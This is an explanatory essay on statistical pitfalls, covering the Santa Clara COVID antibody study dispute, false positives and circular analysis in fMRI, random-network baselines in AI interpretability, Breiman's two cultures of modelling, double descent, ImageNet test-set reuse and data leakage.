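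The death rate among infected people varies most by age. The COVID-19 Forecasting Team, an international group writing in *The Lancet* in 2022, estimated what share of infected people died before vaccines were available. The estimates were about 0.002 per cent at age 7, 0.06 per cent at 30, 1 per cent at 60 and 20 per cent at 90. The median across countries fell from 0.47 per cent in April 2020 to 0.31 per cent in January 2021. Age structure accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between countries, and infections in care homes may explain some of the rest.

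A fatality rate of 0.12 to 0.2 per cent was therefore possible in a young population whose nursing homes escaped infection, but it was too low for most rich countries. *Anti-SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in King County, WA* surveyed another prosperous American county, which includes Seattle, and chose households by address, although part of the sample was not random. It estimated that 3.9 per cent of residents had antibodies in August 2020, that infections were about five times as numerous as positive tests, and that 0.8 per cent of infections had been fatal. Doctors were testing far more people by August than in April, so the fivefold ratio does not refute a higher one in Santa Clara, but the fatality rate is harder to reconcile with the preprint.

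### The case for the Stanford team

The team was right that confirmed cases missed most infections. *COVID-19 Serological Tests* reports that an estimated 19.9 per cent of people in New York City had antibodies when 2.1 per cent had been confirmed as cases, or more than nine infections for every confirmed case. The worldwide figure of 3.4 per cent that Ioannidis criticized in March was also much too high as an estimate of the share of infected people who die. But epidemiologists already knew that cases were an undercount, and the preprint cited earlier estimates of one to six infections per case. Its new claim was that there were 50 to 85 infections per case, which the data could not support.

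In an opinion piece in Scientific American, Shannon Brownlee and Jeanne Lenzer went further. They ridiculed the argument that all the positive tests might have been false, as if the critics believed that nobody in the county had been infected. Gelman had said that the true rate was obviously above zero but that the data were consistent with zero. His objection was that the data didn't establish the survey's estimate. The 956 confirmed cases prove that at least 0.05 per cent of the county had been infected, but the true rate could still have been far below 2.49 per cent.

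The magazine later attached a long list of corrections. It admitted that it had not labeled the piece as opinion, named the authors or disclosed that they had worked with Ioannidis before. The authors had also omitted concerns about recruitment and the fact that independent Stanford faculty could not verify the test's accuracy. In one note, the magazine explained that the critics' point about false positives was a basic principle of such testing. Other corrections concerned a $5,000 donation from an airline's founder. An outside law firm working for Stanford found no evidence that donors had influenced the study, and the statistical criticism did not depend on the donor's motives.

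Brownlee and Lenzer had also published a version of their defence in the magazine *Undark*, where they pointed out that other antibody surveys had unreliable tests too. Gelman replied in *MIT's science magazine misrepresents critics of Stanford study* that false positives are a bigger worry when few people test positive. The correction formula supports this. Lowering the specificity from 99.5 to 98.5 per cent reduces the Santa Clara estimate to zero. If 20 per cent of a sample tests positive and the sensitivity is 80 per cent, the same change lowers the estimated prevalence only from 24.5 to 23.6 per cent.

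### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Bhattacharya became director of the US National Institutes of Health in 2025. The same year, the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argued in *In Covid's Wake* that scientists and journalists had been too intolerant of people who questioned pandemic policies. They may be right about the tone of the debate. Gelman had demanded an apology from the Stanford team, and others had been much ruder. But the team's intervals were incorrect, whether or not its members were treated fairly.

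Gelman and Vehtari also reran the analysis as a teaching example for a textbook on Bayesian statistics, in a notebook they last revised in April 2026. With the counts from the first preprint and the same simple model as in 2020, they obtained an interval of 0.11 to 1.86 per cent. The 2020 interval had started at zero, so it matters little whether the lower end is exactly zero or slightly above it. For the hierarchical model with a weak prior, their software gave a warning that the prior might be influencing the estimate of prevalence more than the data were. Because the individual records were still not public, Gelman and Vehtari assigned the 50 positive tests to participants at random to demonstrate the demographic adjustment.

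## Do the statistical errors of brain imaging recur in the study of neural networks?

Researchers who study the brain with *functional magnetic resonance imaging* (fMRI) often run tens of thousands of statistical tests on one experiment, so they get false positives even when each test is strict. Critics found serious errors in how fMRI researchers dealt with this problem, and researchers have since reported similar errors in the study of artificial neural networks.

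An fMRI scanner tracks changes in the blood's oxygen level, a rough sign of brain activity. Its images consist of small blocks called *voxels*, each with a volume of 1 to 125 cubic millimetres. One image contains 40,000 to 500,000 voxels, according to *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009). The scanner usually takes a new image every two or three seconds while a volunteer switches between two tasks, such as reading words and looking at patterns. The researcher then tests each voxel separately for a difference between the tasks.

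### A dead salmon in the scanner

Craig Bennett, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and three colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They asked it what emotion each person was feeling. In a conference poster, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reported that 16 of the 8,064 voxels they searched were significantly more active while the photographs were showing. They had used a threshold of 0.001, fifty times stricter than the usual 5 per cent. By chance alone, the expected number of voxels past that threshold is

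8,064 × 0.001 = about 8

If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be above 99.9 per cent. Sixteen false positives is twice the expected number, but neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives cluster and their total varies widely from scan to scan. Bennett's team had also counted only groups of at least three adjacent voxels, a common safeguard that did not prevent these false positives.

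The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the salmon, a 5 per cent threshold would become 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. This threshold is too strict when neighbouring voxels are correlated, and it hides real effects. Bennett's team instead used two methods better suited to brain scans. One limits the chance of any false positive in the whole image, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the significant voxels. No voxel in the salmon was significant under either method, even when the team relaxed the limit from 5 to 25 per cent.

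All the main software packages already offered corrections for multiple comparisons, but many researchers did not use them. Bennett, Baird and colleagues reported in the journal version of *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* that 193 of 260 studies (74 per cent) in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used them. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had. Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that he wanted to persuade the minority of researchers who did not use basic corrections to adopt them. Another survey, cited in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found no formal correction in 41 per cent of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012.

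### Choosing voxels by the answer

Edward Vul of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three colleagues in San Diego criticized a different practice. Some studies reported remarkably strong correlations between brain activity and personality or emotion. In one, with 13 volunteers, distress at social rejection had a correlation of .88 with activity in a particular region. Vul's team doubted that such figures were possible, because errors of measurement weaken a correlation:

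observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

*Reliability* is how closely a measure's results agree when researchers repeat it. Vul's team put the reliability of personality questionnaires at .8 or less and that of fMRI at .7 or less. Even if personality and brain activity were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would then be at most √(.8 × .7), or about .75.

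To find out where the higher figures came from, Vul's team wrote to the researchers behind 55 articles, and 53 replied. In 28 cases the analysis was circular. The researchers had calculated each voxel's correlation with the trait, kept the voxels where it was high, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul's team showed with a simulation that this can produce a strong correlation from pure noise. They gave each of 10 imaginary people a random trait score and random values for 10,000 voxels. With so few people, a voxel can pass a 1 per cent significance threshold only if its correlation is above about .7, so the selected voxels show a strong correlation even when there is no real one. In the same way, the team searched 3,315 stocks and found a group whose prices over ten trading days had a correlation of −.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

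The remedy is to use one part of the data to choose the voxels and another part to measure the correlation. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) report, in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"*, that when two researchers reanalysed one study this way, a correlation of about .81 fell to .56. The share of variation explained, the square of the correlation, fell from 66 to 31 per cent. This was the only such reanalysis Vul's team knew of, so it does not show how large the exaggeration usually was.

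Matthew Lieberman, a co-author of the social-rejection study, defended the field with two colleagues in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). They argued that searching the whole brain is a valid way to find regions where some correlation exists, and estimated from Vul's survey that the exaggeration averaged only about .12. They also disputed the ceiling on correlations. Vul's team agreed that a properly corrected search can find regions with a real correlation, but said researchers had also made claims about its strength. A 2005 article that Lieberman co-wrote had said activity in one region explained 74 per cent of the variation in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, compared with 16 per cent for a questionnaire. That comparison makes sense only if the 74 per cent is a fair estimate.

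Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the criticism overstated and its main points familiar. But none of the published commentators denied that circular analysis inflates correlations. That part of the argument applies whatever the data are about, as the stock example shows. The ceiling of .75 was easier to dispute because it depended on how reliable brain scans are.

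### Wrong assumptions about noise

Thomas Nichols, who had defended the field's methods in 2009, later helped expose a fault in one of its standard corrections. Many researchers test clusters of voxels instead of single ones. They keep every voxel that passes a preliminary threshold, then check whether any group of adjacent voxels is larger than noise would normally produce. The usual formulas for predicting the size of noise clusters assumed that the correlation between two voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve, and that images are equally smooth everywhere. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) explains that in real scans the correlation extends further than the curve allows and smoothness varies across the brain. Noise can therefore form larger clusters than the formulas predict.

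Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, measured the effect with scans of healthy people resting in the scanner. They sorted the scans into random groups and analysed them as if the volunteers had been performing a task, so any significant activation was false. In 3 million such analyses, methods that should have given a false positive 5 per cent of the time did so up to 70 per cent of the time. Reimers (2016) quotes this figure from the article's abstract in *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?* The 70 per cent is the chance that an analysis of pure noise contains at least one false cluster. Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) pointed out that it does not mean 70 per cent of published findings are false.

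The errors were worst when researchers set the preliminary threshold at 0.01. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* replied that cluster tests fail only at low thresholds like this one, and that the theory behind them predicts this failure. Eklund's team had also found that the formulas worked much better at 0.001. But in their 2018 tests, the standard methods still gave too many false positives at 0.001 on scans from Beijing.

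The 2016 article also stated that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", roughly the number in existence. Nichols soon tried to withdraw the sentence. According to *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a post on the blog of his research group, NISOX, the journal first refused because the change corrected an interpretation and not a fact. It then agreed, and the corrected sentence referred only to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results. Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump* reported that Nichols reduced the figure to about 3,500 studies, and the 2018 article estimated that at least 10 per cent of 23,000 studies had used the worst setting. Discover's *Cluster Failure* adds his estimate that another 33 per cent, about three times as many, had made no correction for multiple comparisons, which was the problem in the salmon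 study.

Eklund and his colleagues recommended *permutation tests*. To compare two groups of volunteers, a researcher shuffles the group labels many times and records the largest cluster each time, then compares the real result with these clusters instead of relying on a formula for the noise. All three main software packages offered versions of this test by 2018. It gave the right error rate for comparisons between two groups but not always for a single group, apparently because breathing and heartbeats left similar traces in many people's scans. Fixing this problem required knowledge of the scanner and the body as well as statistics.

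Most of these critics worked in or near brain imaging. Bennett and his co-authors worked in departments of psychology and brain science, Vul's team studied psychology, and Anders Eklund and Hans Knutsson were at a centre for medical imaging in Sweden. Nichols was a professor of statistics, but he had published on errors in fMRI analysis since at least 2003, so he already specialized in the field's methods. An outsider could have estimated the number of false positives by multiplying 8,064 by 0.001, but would have needed real scans to discover how noise spreads across them.

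### Explanations of random networks

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through layers of simple units. Training adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that determine how strongly the units affect one another. For each input, every unit takes a value called its *activation*. *Interpretability* researchers try to use these activations to explain what the network computes. A network may have millions of activations, which gives researchers even more places to find a chance pattern than a brain scan does.

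In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues gave an early warning in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an input, often a picture, that supposedly mattered most to the network's answer. Adebayo's team replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, which destroys whatever the networks have learned, and drew the maps again. Some kinds of map changed a great deal, but others barely did. A map that looks the same after this change cannot explain what the network had learned, however sensible it looks.

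*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, collects similar results for other methods. It uses the term "dead salmon" for an explanation that a method produces for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

| Method | What the researcher does | What can happen with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Highlights the parts of an input that matter most to the output | The map still looks plausible |
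| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations | The classifier is surprisingly accurate |
| Sparse autoencoder | Trains a second network to describe the activations as a few active features from a long list | The features still seem to have meanings |
| Circuit discovery | Looks for a small part of the network that reproduces its behaviour | Several incompatible circuits fit |
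| Causal abstraction | Matches parts of the network to the steps of a proposed algorithm | The match appears to succeed |

The paper's first demonstration closely follows the salmon study. The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews into BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. They then looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was favourable, and some passed the 5 per cent threshold. The researchers did not expect these weak correlations to survive a correction for multiple comparisons.

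A second test revealed a problem that such a correction cannot remove. The researchers trained probes to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews using the activations of ordinary, trained BERT. At every layer the probes did much better than guessing. The researchers then repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of random copies + 1)

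With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. No layer of trained BERT differed significantly from the copies. Its advantage over them did rise in the later layers, so training may have taught BERT something about sentiment, but the result shows that doing better than guessing is weak evidence of this.

The salmon had no access to the photographs, but a network with random weights still receives the sentence. The words "dull" and "superb" produce different activations in it, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The information the probe finds is real, but it is a mistake to conclude that the network computed it. *The Dead Salmons* makes this point about parts of speech, where only BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies. Much of the information was already present in the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent words.

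Some findings hold up when a trained model is compared with versions whose layers have random weights. When the researchers probed a small model called Pythia for the latitude and longitude of places, the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation. After the embeddings had passed through random layers, the figure was about 38 per cent. By the final layers, the trained model did clearly better than the random versions, so it had learned something about geography beyond its embeddings, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

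Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results too. Anthropic used one in 2024 to extract interpretable features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *The Dead Salmons* cites two 2025 studies that found problems with the method. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it often failed to generalize, and Heap and colleagues found that it also produces apparently interpretable features from language models with random weights. A feature may respond only to French text, for example, because French words differ from English ones in the input, even if the model hasn't learned French. The features of trained models may still be meaningful, but a researcher who wants to credit one to training needs to look for it in an untrained copy of the same model.

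### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons* proposes that researchers treat an explanation of a neural network as a statistical estimate. The explanation is a simpler model for answering questions about the network, such as what it would output if someone switched off a particular unit. The researcher has to state which questions matter, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. The best explanation has the smallest average error over those questions. The researcher should also report how much the explanation changes with different data, and test it against alternatives such as a random network.

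These steps cannot show which explanation is correct if several do equally well. An explanation is *identifiable* if the chosen questions single it out. In the paper's example, a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone is enough to produce the right output, and one who switches off A finds the same of B. Each could publish an account that correctly predicts the network's output for every input, but the accounts would disagree about which unit matters.

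A researcher can tell the accounts apart by setting the units to particular values. If X is 0 and the researcher sets B to 1, the real network outputs 1.

| Proposed explanation | Normal running | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | Correct | Correct | Wrong when X is 0 |
| Only B matters | Correct | Wrong when X is 0 | Correct |
| Both matter | Correct | Correct | Correct |

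A preference for simple explanations would not help, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple and both are wrong. Larger networks often have backup routes of this kind, and other units may compensate when a researcher disables one that seemed important. Nobody knows in advance which interventions in such a network will distinguish the candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits.

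The paper argues that many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as random baselines and testing on fresh data, are already statistical. This is its answer to some interpretability researchers who may say that better methods will fix the failures one by one. It exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to find hypotheses, and does not estimate how many published explanations would fail its tests. Bennett counted uncorrected studies and Vul surveyed researchers, but a list of failures can't show how common they are. Eklund's team had to retract its claim about 40,000 studies because it had mistaken evidence that failures occur for evidence of how common they are.

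### What complete access can fix

A neural network is much easier to study than a brain. Researchers can copy it, change any weight, run it again on the same input and record every activation without a scanner's noise. Eklund's team had to use resting volunteers as a stand-in for brains in which nothing relevant was happening, whereas an interpretability researcher can make a hundred random networks on demand. Even 20 are enough to bring the smallest possible p-value just below 5 per cent.

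This makes some of brain imaging's errors easier to avoid. A researcher who finds a striking unit among thousands can test it on new sentences, which removes the circularity that Vul's team criticized and usually takes little more than computing time. The formulas for how noise spreads between voxels have no direct counterpart in neural networks, where a permutation or randomization test can take their place. But researchers still have to choose the right comparison. Randomizing every weight tests whether training mattered at all, while randomizing all but the embeddings, as in the geography test, shows what the later layers add. To choose between them, a researcher has to know where in the network the information could have come from.

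Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in 2017 that complete access to a system does not guarantee understanding it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They could record all of its roughly 3,500 transistors, and engineers already knew how it worked. The chip ran three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which stood in for an animal's behaviour.

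In one experiment, Jonas and Kording copied studies in which neuroscientists damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. They disabled the chip's transistors one at a time. Many were necessary for all three games and many for none, but some were necessary for only one. Each transistor does a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, and one game may happen to depend on it. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the chip has transistors for *Donkey Kong*. The measurement was exact and repeatable, so neither a correction for multiple comparisons nor fresh data would have exposed the mistake. Testing more games could have shortened the list of transistors that only *Donkey Kong* needed, but it would not have revealed what any of them did.

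A chip is an imperfect model of a brain, because engineers designed it in separate parts and it has few backups, so a single broken transistor can stop everything. It is also an imperfect model of a neural network, which acquires its structure through training. But in all three, a researcher can mistake what a part does by looking only at what fails without it. If disabling a unit in a language model stops it from translating French, the unit may store French vocabulary, or it may do something more basic that translation requires. To tell these apart, a researcher needs a hypothesis about how translation works and an experiment whose result would differ between the two cases.

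## Why do statisticians and machine-learning researchers judge models differently?

A researcher can often predict what a system will do without knowing how it works. Leo Breiman, a professor of statistics at Berkeley, complained in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that his fellow statisticians undervalued this kind of success. He sided with the computer scientists, physicists and engineers who had built up *machine learning*, in which programs find patterns in data, and who were solving prediction problems that most statisticians had left alone.

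### Two cultures

Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs, such as today's weather, into outputs, such as tomorrow's ozone level. In the *data modelling* culture, to which he guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged, an analyst assumes a formula for what happens inside the box, with random noise and unknown numbers called parameters. The analyst estimates the parameters, checks that the formula fits, and reads the estimates as facts about nature. In the *algorithmic modelling* culture, the analyst treats the inside of the box as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts the output. The analyst judges the procedure by its out-of-sample error, which is its error on a *test set* of data not used in training. This measure is unfair if there is data leakage, meaning that information from the test set reaches the model during training.

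Breiman had joined the second culture during 13 years as a consultant. In one project he had to predict whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. He used 25,000 compounds to build a *decision tree*, a sequence of yes–no questions. On 5,000 others it was right about 95 per cent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. He assumed no model of how spectra arise, but he needed some chemistry to draw up the 1,500 candidate questions, which he based on the known hallmarks of chlorine. When he described the method to a friend, a prominent statistician, the friend first asked what the model for the data was.

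Breiman's main objection to data modelling was that its conclusions are about the model, and apply to nature only if the model resembles nature. He thought the usual checks were too weak to show that it does. In a simulation with seven input variables, he made the true relationship more and more curved, and standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme.

### Breiman's three lessons

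He drew three lessons from machine learning. The first was that many different models often predict equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same events. An analyst who wants the best five of 30 variables has 142,506 sets to choose from, and several usually have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. Each of these sets would lead the analyst to a different conclusion about which variables matter.

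Breiman's second lesson was that accuracy and simplicity conflict. A single decision tree is easy to follow. A *random forest* consists of many trees, each grown with some randomness, which vote on the answer. On one set of breast cancer data, his forest cut the error from a single tree's 5.9 per cent to 2.9 per cent, but a vote of 100 trees is hard to follow.

The third lesson concerned the number of variables. Statisticians usually tried to reduce it, to escape what the mathematician Richard Bellman had called the curse of dimensionality. Breiman pointed to methods that increased it instead. An analyst who starts with 30 variables and adds their products and powers up to the fourth degree has about 40,000, and some methods can extract a little information from each.

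Breiman's best evidence came from the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone will survive is wrong for 20.6 per cent of them. *Logistic regression*, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of variables into a probability, was wrong for 17.4 per cent, and a random forest for 12.3 per cent, or about eight fewer patients. The logistic regression ranked the 7th and 11th of the 19 variables as most important, but with those two alone its error rose to 22.9 per cent, worse than predicting survival for everyone. The forest ranked the 12th and 17th highest, and these were so closely related that either one alone predicted as well as both together. Breiman concluded that a model that predicts better also gives more reliable information about the underlying mechanism.

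### Cox, Efron and the case for explanation

*Statistical Science* printed several replies with Breiman's article. David Cox of Oxford accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box may be best when future cases closely resemble past ones, as in flood forecasting. But people often want a prediction for conditions that the data do not cover. Cox gave the example of predicting how cancer rates would change if the medical use of X-rays were cut by 10 per cent. Nobody can set aside a test set for that question, because the cut has not happened. Breiman agreed about such cases, but replied that starting from a formal model was not tenable in many new problems, such as the analysis of thousands of genes at once.

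Bradley Efron of Stanford thought prediction alone was only occasionally enough. A post office needs only a method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but the doctor who first analysed the hepatitis records also wanted to understand the disease. Twenty years later, another commentary, *The Two Cultures*, made a similar objection, that Breiman had mistaken one part of science for the whole.

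In a hypothetical example, a factory wants to predict how much lung function its workers have lost. Model A uses only years of employment, and model B uses only an index of dust exposure. Each model predicts the loss by multiplying its variable by two.

| Worker | Years employed | Dust index | Actual loss (%) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
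| 3 | 15 | 16 | 33 | 30 | 32 |
| 4 | 20 | 19 | 37 | 40 | 38 |

Both models are wrong by 2 points on average, so an insurer predicting the next worker's loss could use either. But if the factory installed a ventilation system that held a worker's dust index to 5 after ten years, model A would still predict a loss of 20 per cent, while model B would predict 10. The factory can't use the test error to choose between them, because years and dust rose together in the data. It needs data on workers with many years of service but little exposure to dust, such as long-serving office staff, or knowledge of what dust does to lungs.

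Breiman's rule about accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting a model, as with the 7th and 11th variables in the hepatitis data. But it cannot be used to choose between models that predict equally well, and his first lesson was that such models are common.

### Were the new methods really better?

Efron had also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because their inventors choose favourable examples and put less effort into the old method. David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, developed this complaint in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). He had long worked on credit scoring, so he knew how lenders used *classifiers*, rules that assign cases to categories such as good and bad risks.

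Hand argued that simple methods achieve most of the possible improvement. He took ten data sets at random and compared *linear discriminant analysis*, a method from the 1930s that separates groups with a weighted sum, with the best result he could find in the literature. In one set, always guessing the commonest category gave an error of 76.0 per cent. The old method reduced this to 8.3 per cent and the best one to 1.4 per cent, so the old method had achieved

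(76.0 − 8.3) / (76.0 − 1.4) = 91 per cent

of the possible gain. Across the ten sets, the share ran from 85 to 100 per cent. Hand also cited the finding, familiar from Dawes's work, that equal weights do nearly as well as carefully chosen ones.

Hand argues that the remaining gain may vanish in practice because the people a bank lends to next year will differ from those in its records. The categories may be arbitrary, and some mistakes cost more than others. A researcher may also be better at using a favourite method than at using its rivals. Judging how much each of these problems matters requires knowledge of the business.

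Despite the 91 per cent share, the old method in the same example made about six times as many errors as the best one, as Hand acknowledged. Jerome Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that a new method can be important progress even though people may exaggerate its merits. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected someone of Hand's experience to supply more examples of complex models failing. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that there had been substantial advances and doubted only how large they were in practice. He also conceded that the ratio of errors might be the right measure for reading handwritten postcodes, where the data change little over time.

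One of the replies to Breiman had already described a case that fits Hand's argument. Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac, an American credit-scoring company, built a logistic regression with 162 weights. Only one weight was statistically significant, so the formula explained almost nothing, yet it predicted slightly better than a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connections. The regression also did better than a smaller, more traditional formula on data from one, two and three years later.

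Hand's argument has held up better for tabular data than for images, where neural networks later beat the older methods by a wide margin. In medicine, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed comparisons of machine learning with logistic regression in 2019. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* reports that they found inconclusive evidence that machine learning was better, and low quality or a high risk of bias in the comparisons.

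More recent clinical studies show a similar pattern. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models for identifying stroke patients who will not recover even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. It compares them by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the bad outcome than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Regression models averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.78 to 0.87. Machine-learning models averaged 0.81 but ranged more widely, from 0.65 to 0.98, probably because many researchers trained them on few patients. The averages do not show which method is better because they come from different groups of patients, and two of the studies found machine learning slightly ahead.

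In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults with HIV, logistic regression scored slightly better than the other main models. The researchers thought machine learning might need large data sets and extensive tuning to do much better. Those conditions are common in companies that build image and language models but unusual in a single clinic.

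### More parameters than data

Statisticians had long warned that fitting many parameters to few data risks *overfitting*, in which a model fits chance patterns in the training data. Efron and a colleague wrote in 1983 that it was unwise to fit 19 variables to data from 155 hepatitis patients. But neural networks often predict new examples well even when they have more parameters than training examples and make no errors on those training examples.

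Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a related pattern, *double descent*, in 2019. As an analyst adds parameters, the error on new data first falls and then rises, which is what textbooks predict. The error peaks at about the point where the model can fit the training data perfectly, then falls again with still more parameters.

A linear formula shows how this can happen. When there are as many weights as data points, usually only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and it also fits the noise, often with large weights that nearly cancel out. With more weights than data points, infinitely many sets fit exactly, and the usual procedure picks the one with the smallest weights. Suppose each input is the true answer plus its own random error. Adding parameters then makes the solution simpler, because with far more inputs than data points, the smallest weights are spread almost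 evenly over the inputs. The errors largely cancel, since the average of 100 independent errors is typically a tenth of the size of one.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory. Physicists had described double descent by 1989, and it also occurs in linear models and random forests. By 1995, Bayesian statisticians commonly fit models with more parameters than data points. In his reply to Breiman, Efron had already written that models with more "knobs" than data must owe their success to some form of biased estimation, a built-in preference for some answers over others. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) also traces the second descent to well-chosen biases.

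Wilson supports the argument with a type of guarantee that dates from the 1980s. In simplified form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples and b is the length in bits of the compressed model, under a coding scheme fixed in advance. The formula does not include the number of parameters. With 50,000 examples and δ at 5 per cent, a network that compresses to 8,000 bits has a true error rate at most 24 percentage points above its training error. For a network that compresses to a million bits, the limit is more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Wilson cites a network with millions of parameters for which a guarantee of this kind limited the error on a standard image test to 16.6 per cent.

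Wilson concedes that two other established theories fail here. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity both measure how well a type of model can fit random labels, and large networks can fit them perfectly. For the most part, researchers can apply the successful theory only after training a network, because they have to measure how far it compresses. Why larger networks tend to reach more compressible solutions is still unknown. The mathematics was sound, but statisticians who relied on the faulty rule of thumb about counting parameters would have discouraged a method that worked.

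### Using one test set for ten years

Another expectation concerned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For almost a decade, researchers had tuned and compared image classifiers on the same pictures, so some models may have come out ahead only because they suited those pictures. This looks like a problem of multiple comparisons. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) describe the worry as conventional wisdom in machine learning, so researchers in that field shared it with statisticians.

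Recht's team, computer scientists at Berkeley, collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period and had workers check them under nearly the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, a well-known early network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent and stayed in 64th place. The relationship was close to

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

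By this formula, a model that scored 60 per cent on the old pictures would score 46.4 on the new ones, and one that scored 80 would score 68.6, so the better model loses less. If researchers had merely been adapting their models to the old pictures, the later, more accurate models should have lost more.

A rough calculation makes the result less surprising. Suppose that 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and make independent errors. On 10,000 pictures, the best of their scores would typically be only about 1.3 points too high. Repeated tuning could inflate the best score more, but real models share many of their errors, so luck would inflate it less.

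Recht and colleagues thought the new pictures were slightly harder. They recorded how often workers agreed that a picture showed the object in its label, and built three test sets from the same pool.

| New test set | Workers who selected each picture, on average | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Pictures that at least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
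| Pictures that workers selected most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

Small choices in collecting pictures can change accuracy by 14 points. But workers had selected the old pictures 71 per cent of the time, about as often as the matched ones, so differences in selection rate cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy. Recht's team also could not rule out that reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the models' ranking unchanged.

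The experiment supports Hand's warning that accuracy on a researcher's data may not carry over to new cases, even when they come from the same source. He also suggested that the advantage of sophisticated methods might disappear, but it did not here. Only models with similar scores changed places. For example, the first-place model dropped to third, and the fourth-place model, which had scored 0.4 points lower than it on the old pictures, moved up to first.

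## How does data leakage spoil science done with machine learning?

Recht's team could test the ImageNet rankings on new photographs, but political scientists who want to predict civil wars can't get new cases so easily. They usually have to train and test a model on parts of the same data. When there are few cases, researchers often use *cross-validation*. They might divide the cases into ten parts, train the model on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat this until every part has been the test set once.

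Data leakage makes a model look more accurate than it is. The leaked information may come from the test cases or from any other source the model would not have in real use.

### A pattern in random numbers

In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the statisticians Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman demonstrate leakage with data that contain no pattern. They generated 50 cases, split evenly between two classes, and 5,000 predictors made of random numbers. No model can do better than guessing on such data, so the true error rate is 50 per cent. They picked the 100 predictors most strongly correlated with the classes, then cross-validated a simple classifier that used only those. Its measured error averaged 3 per cent.

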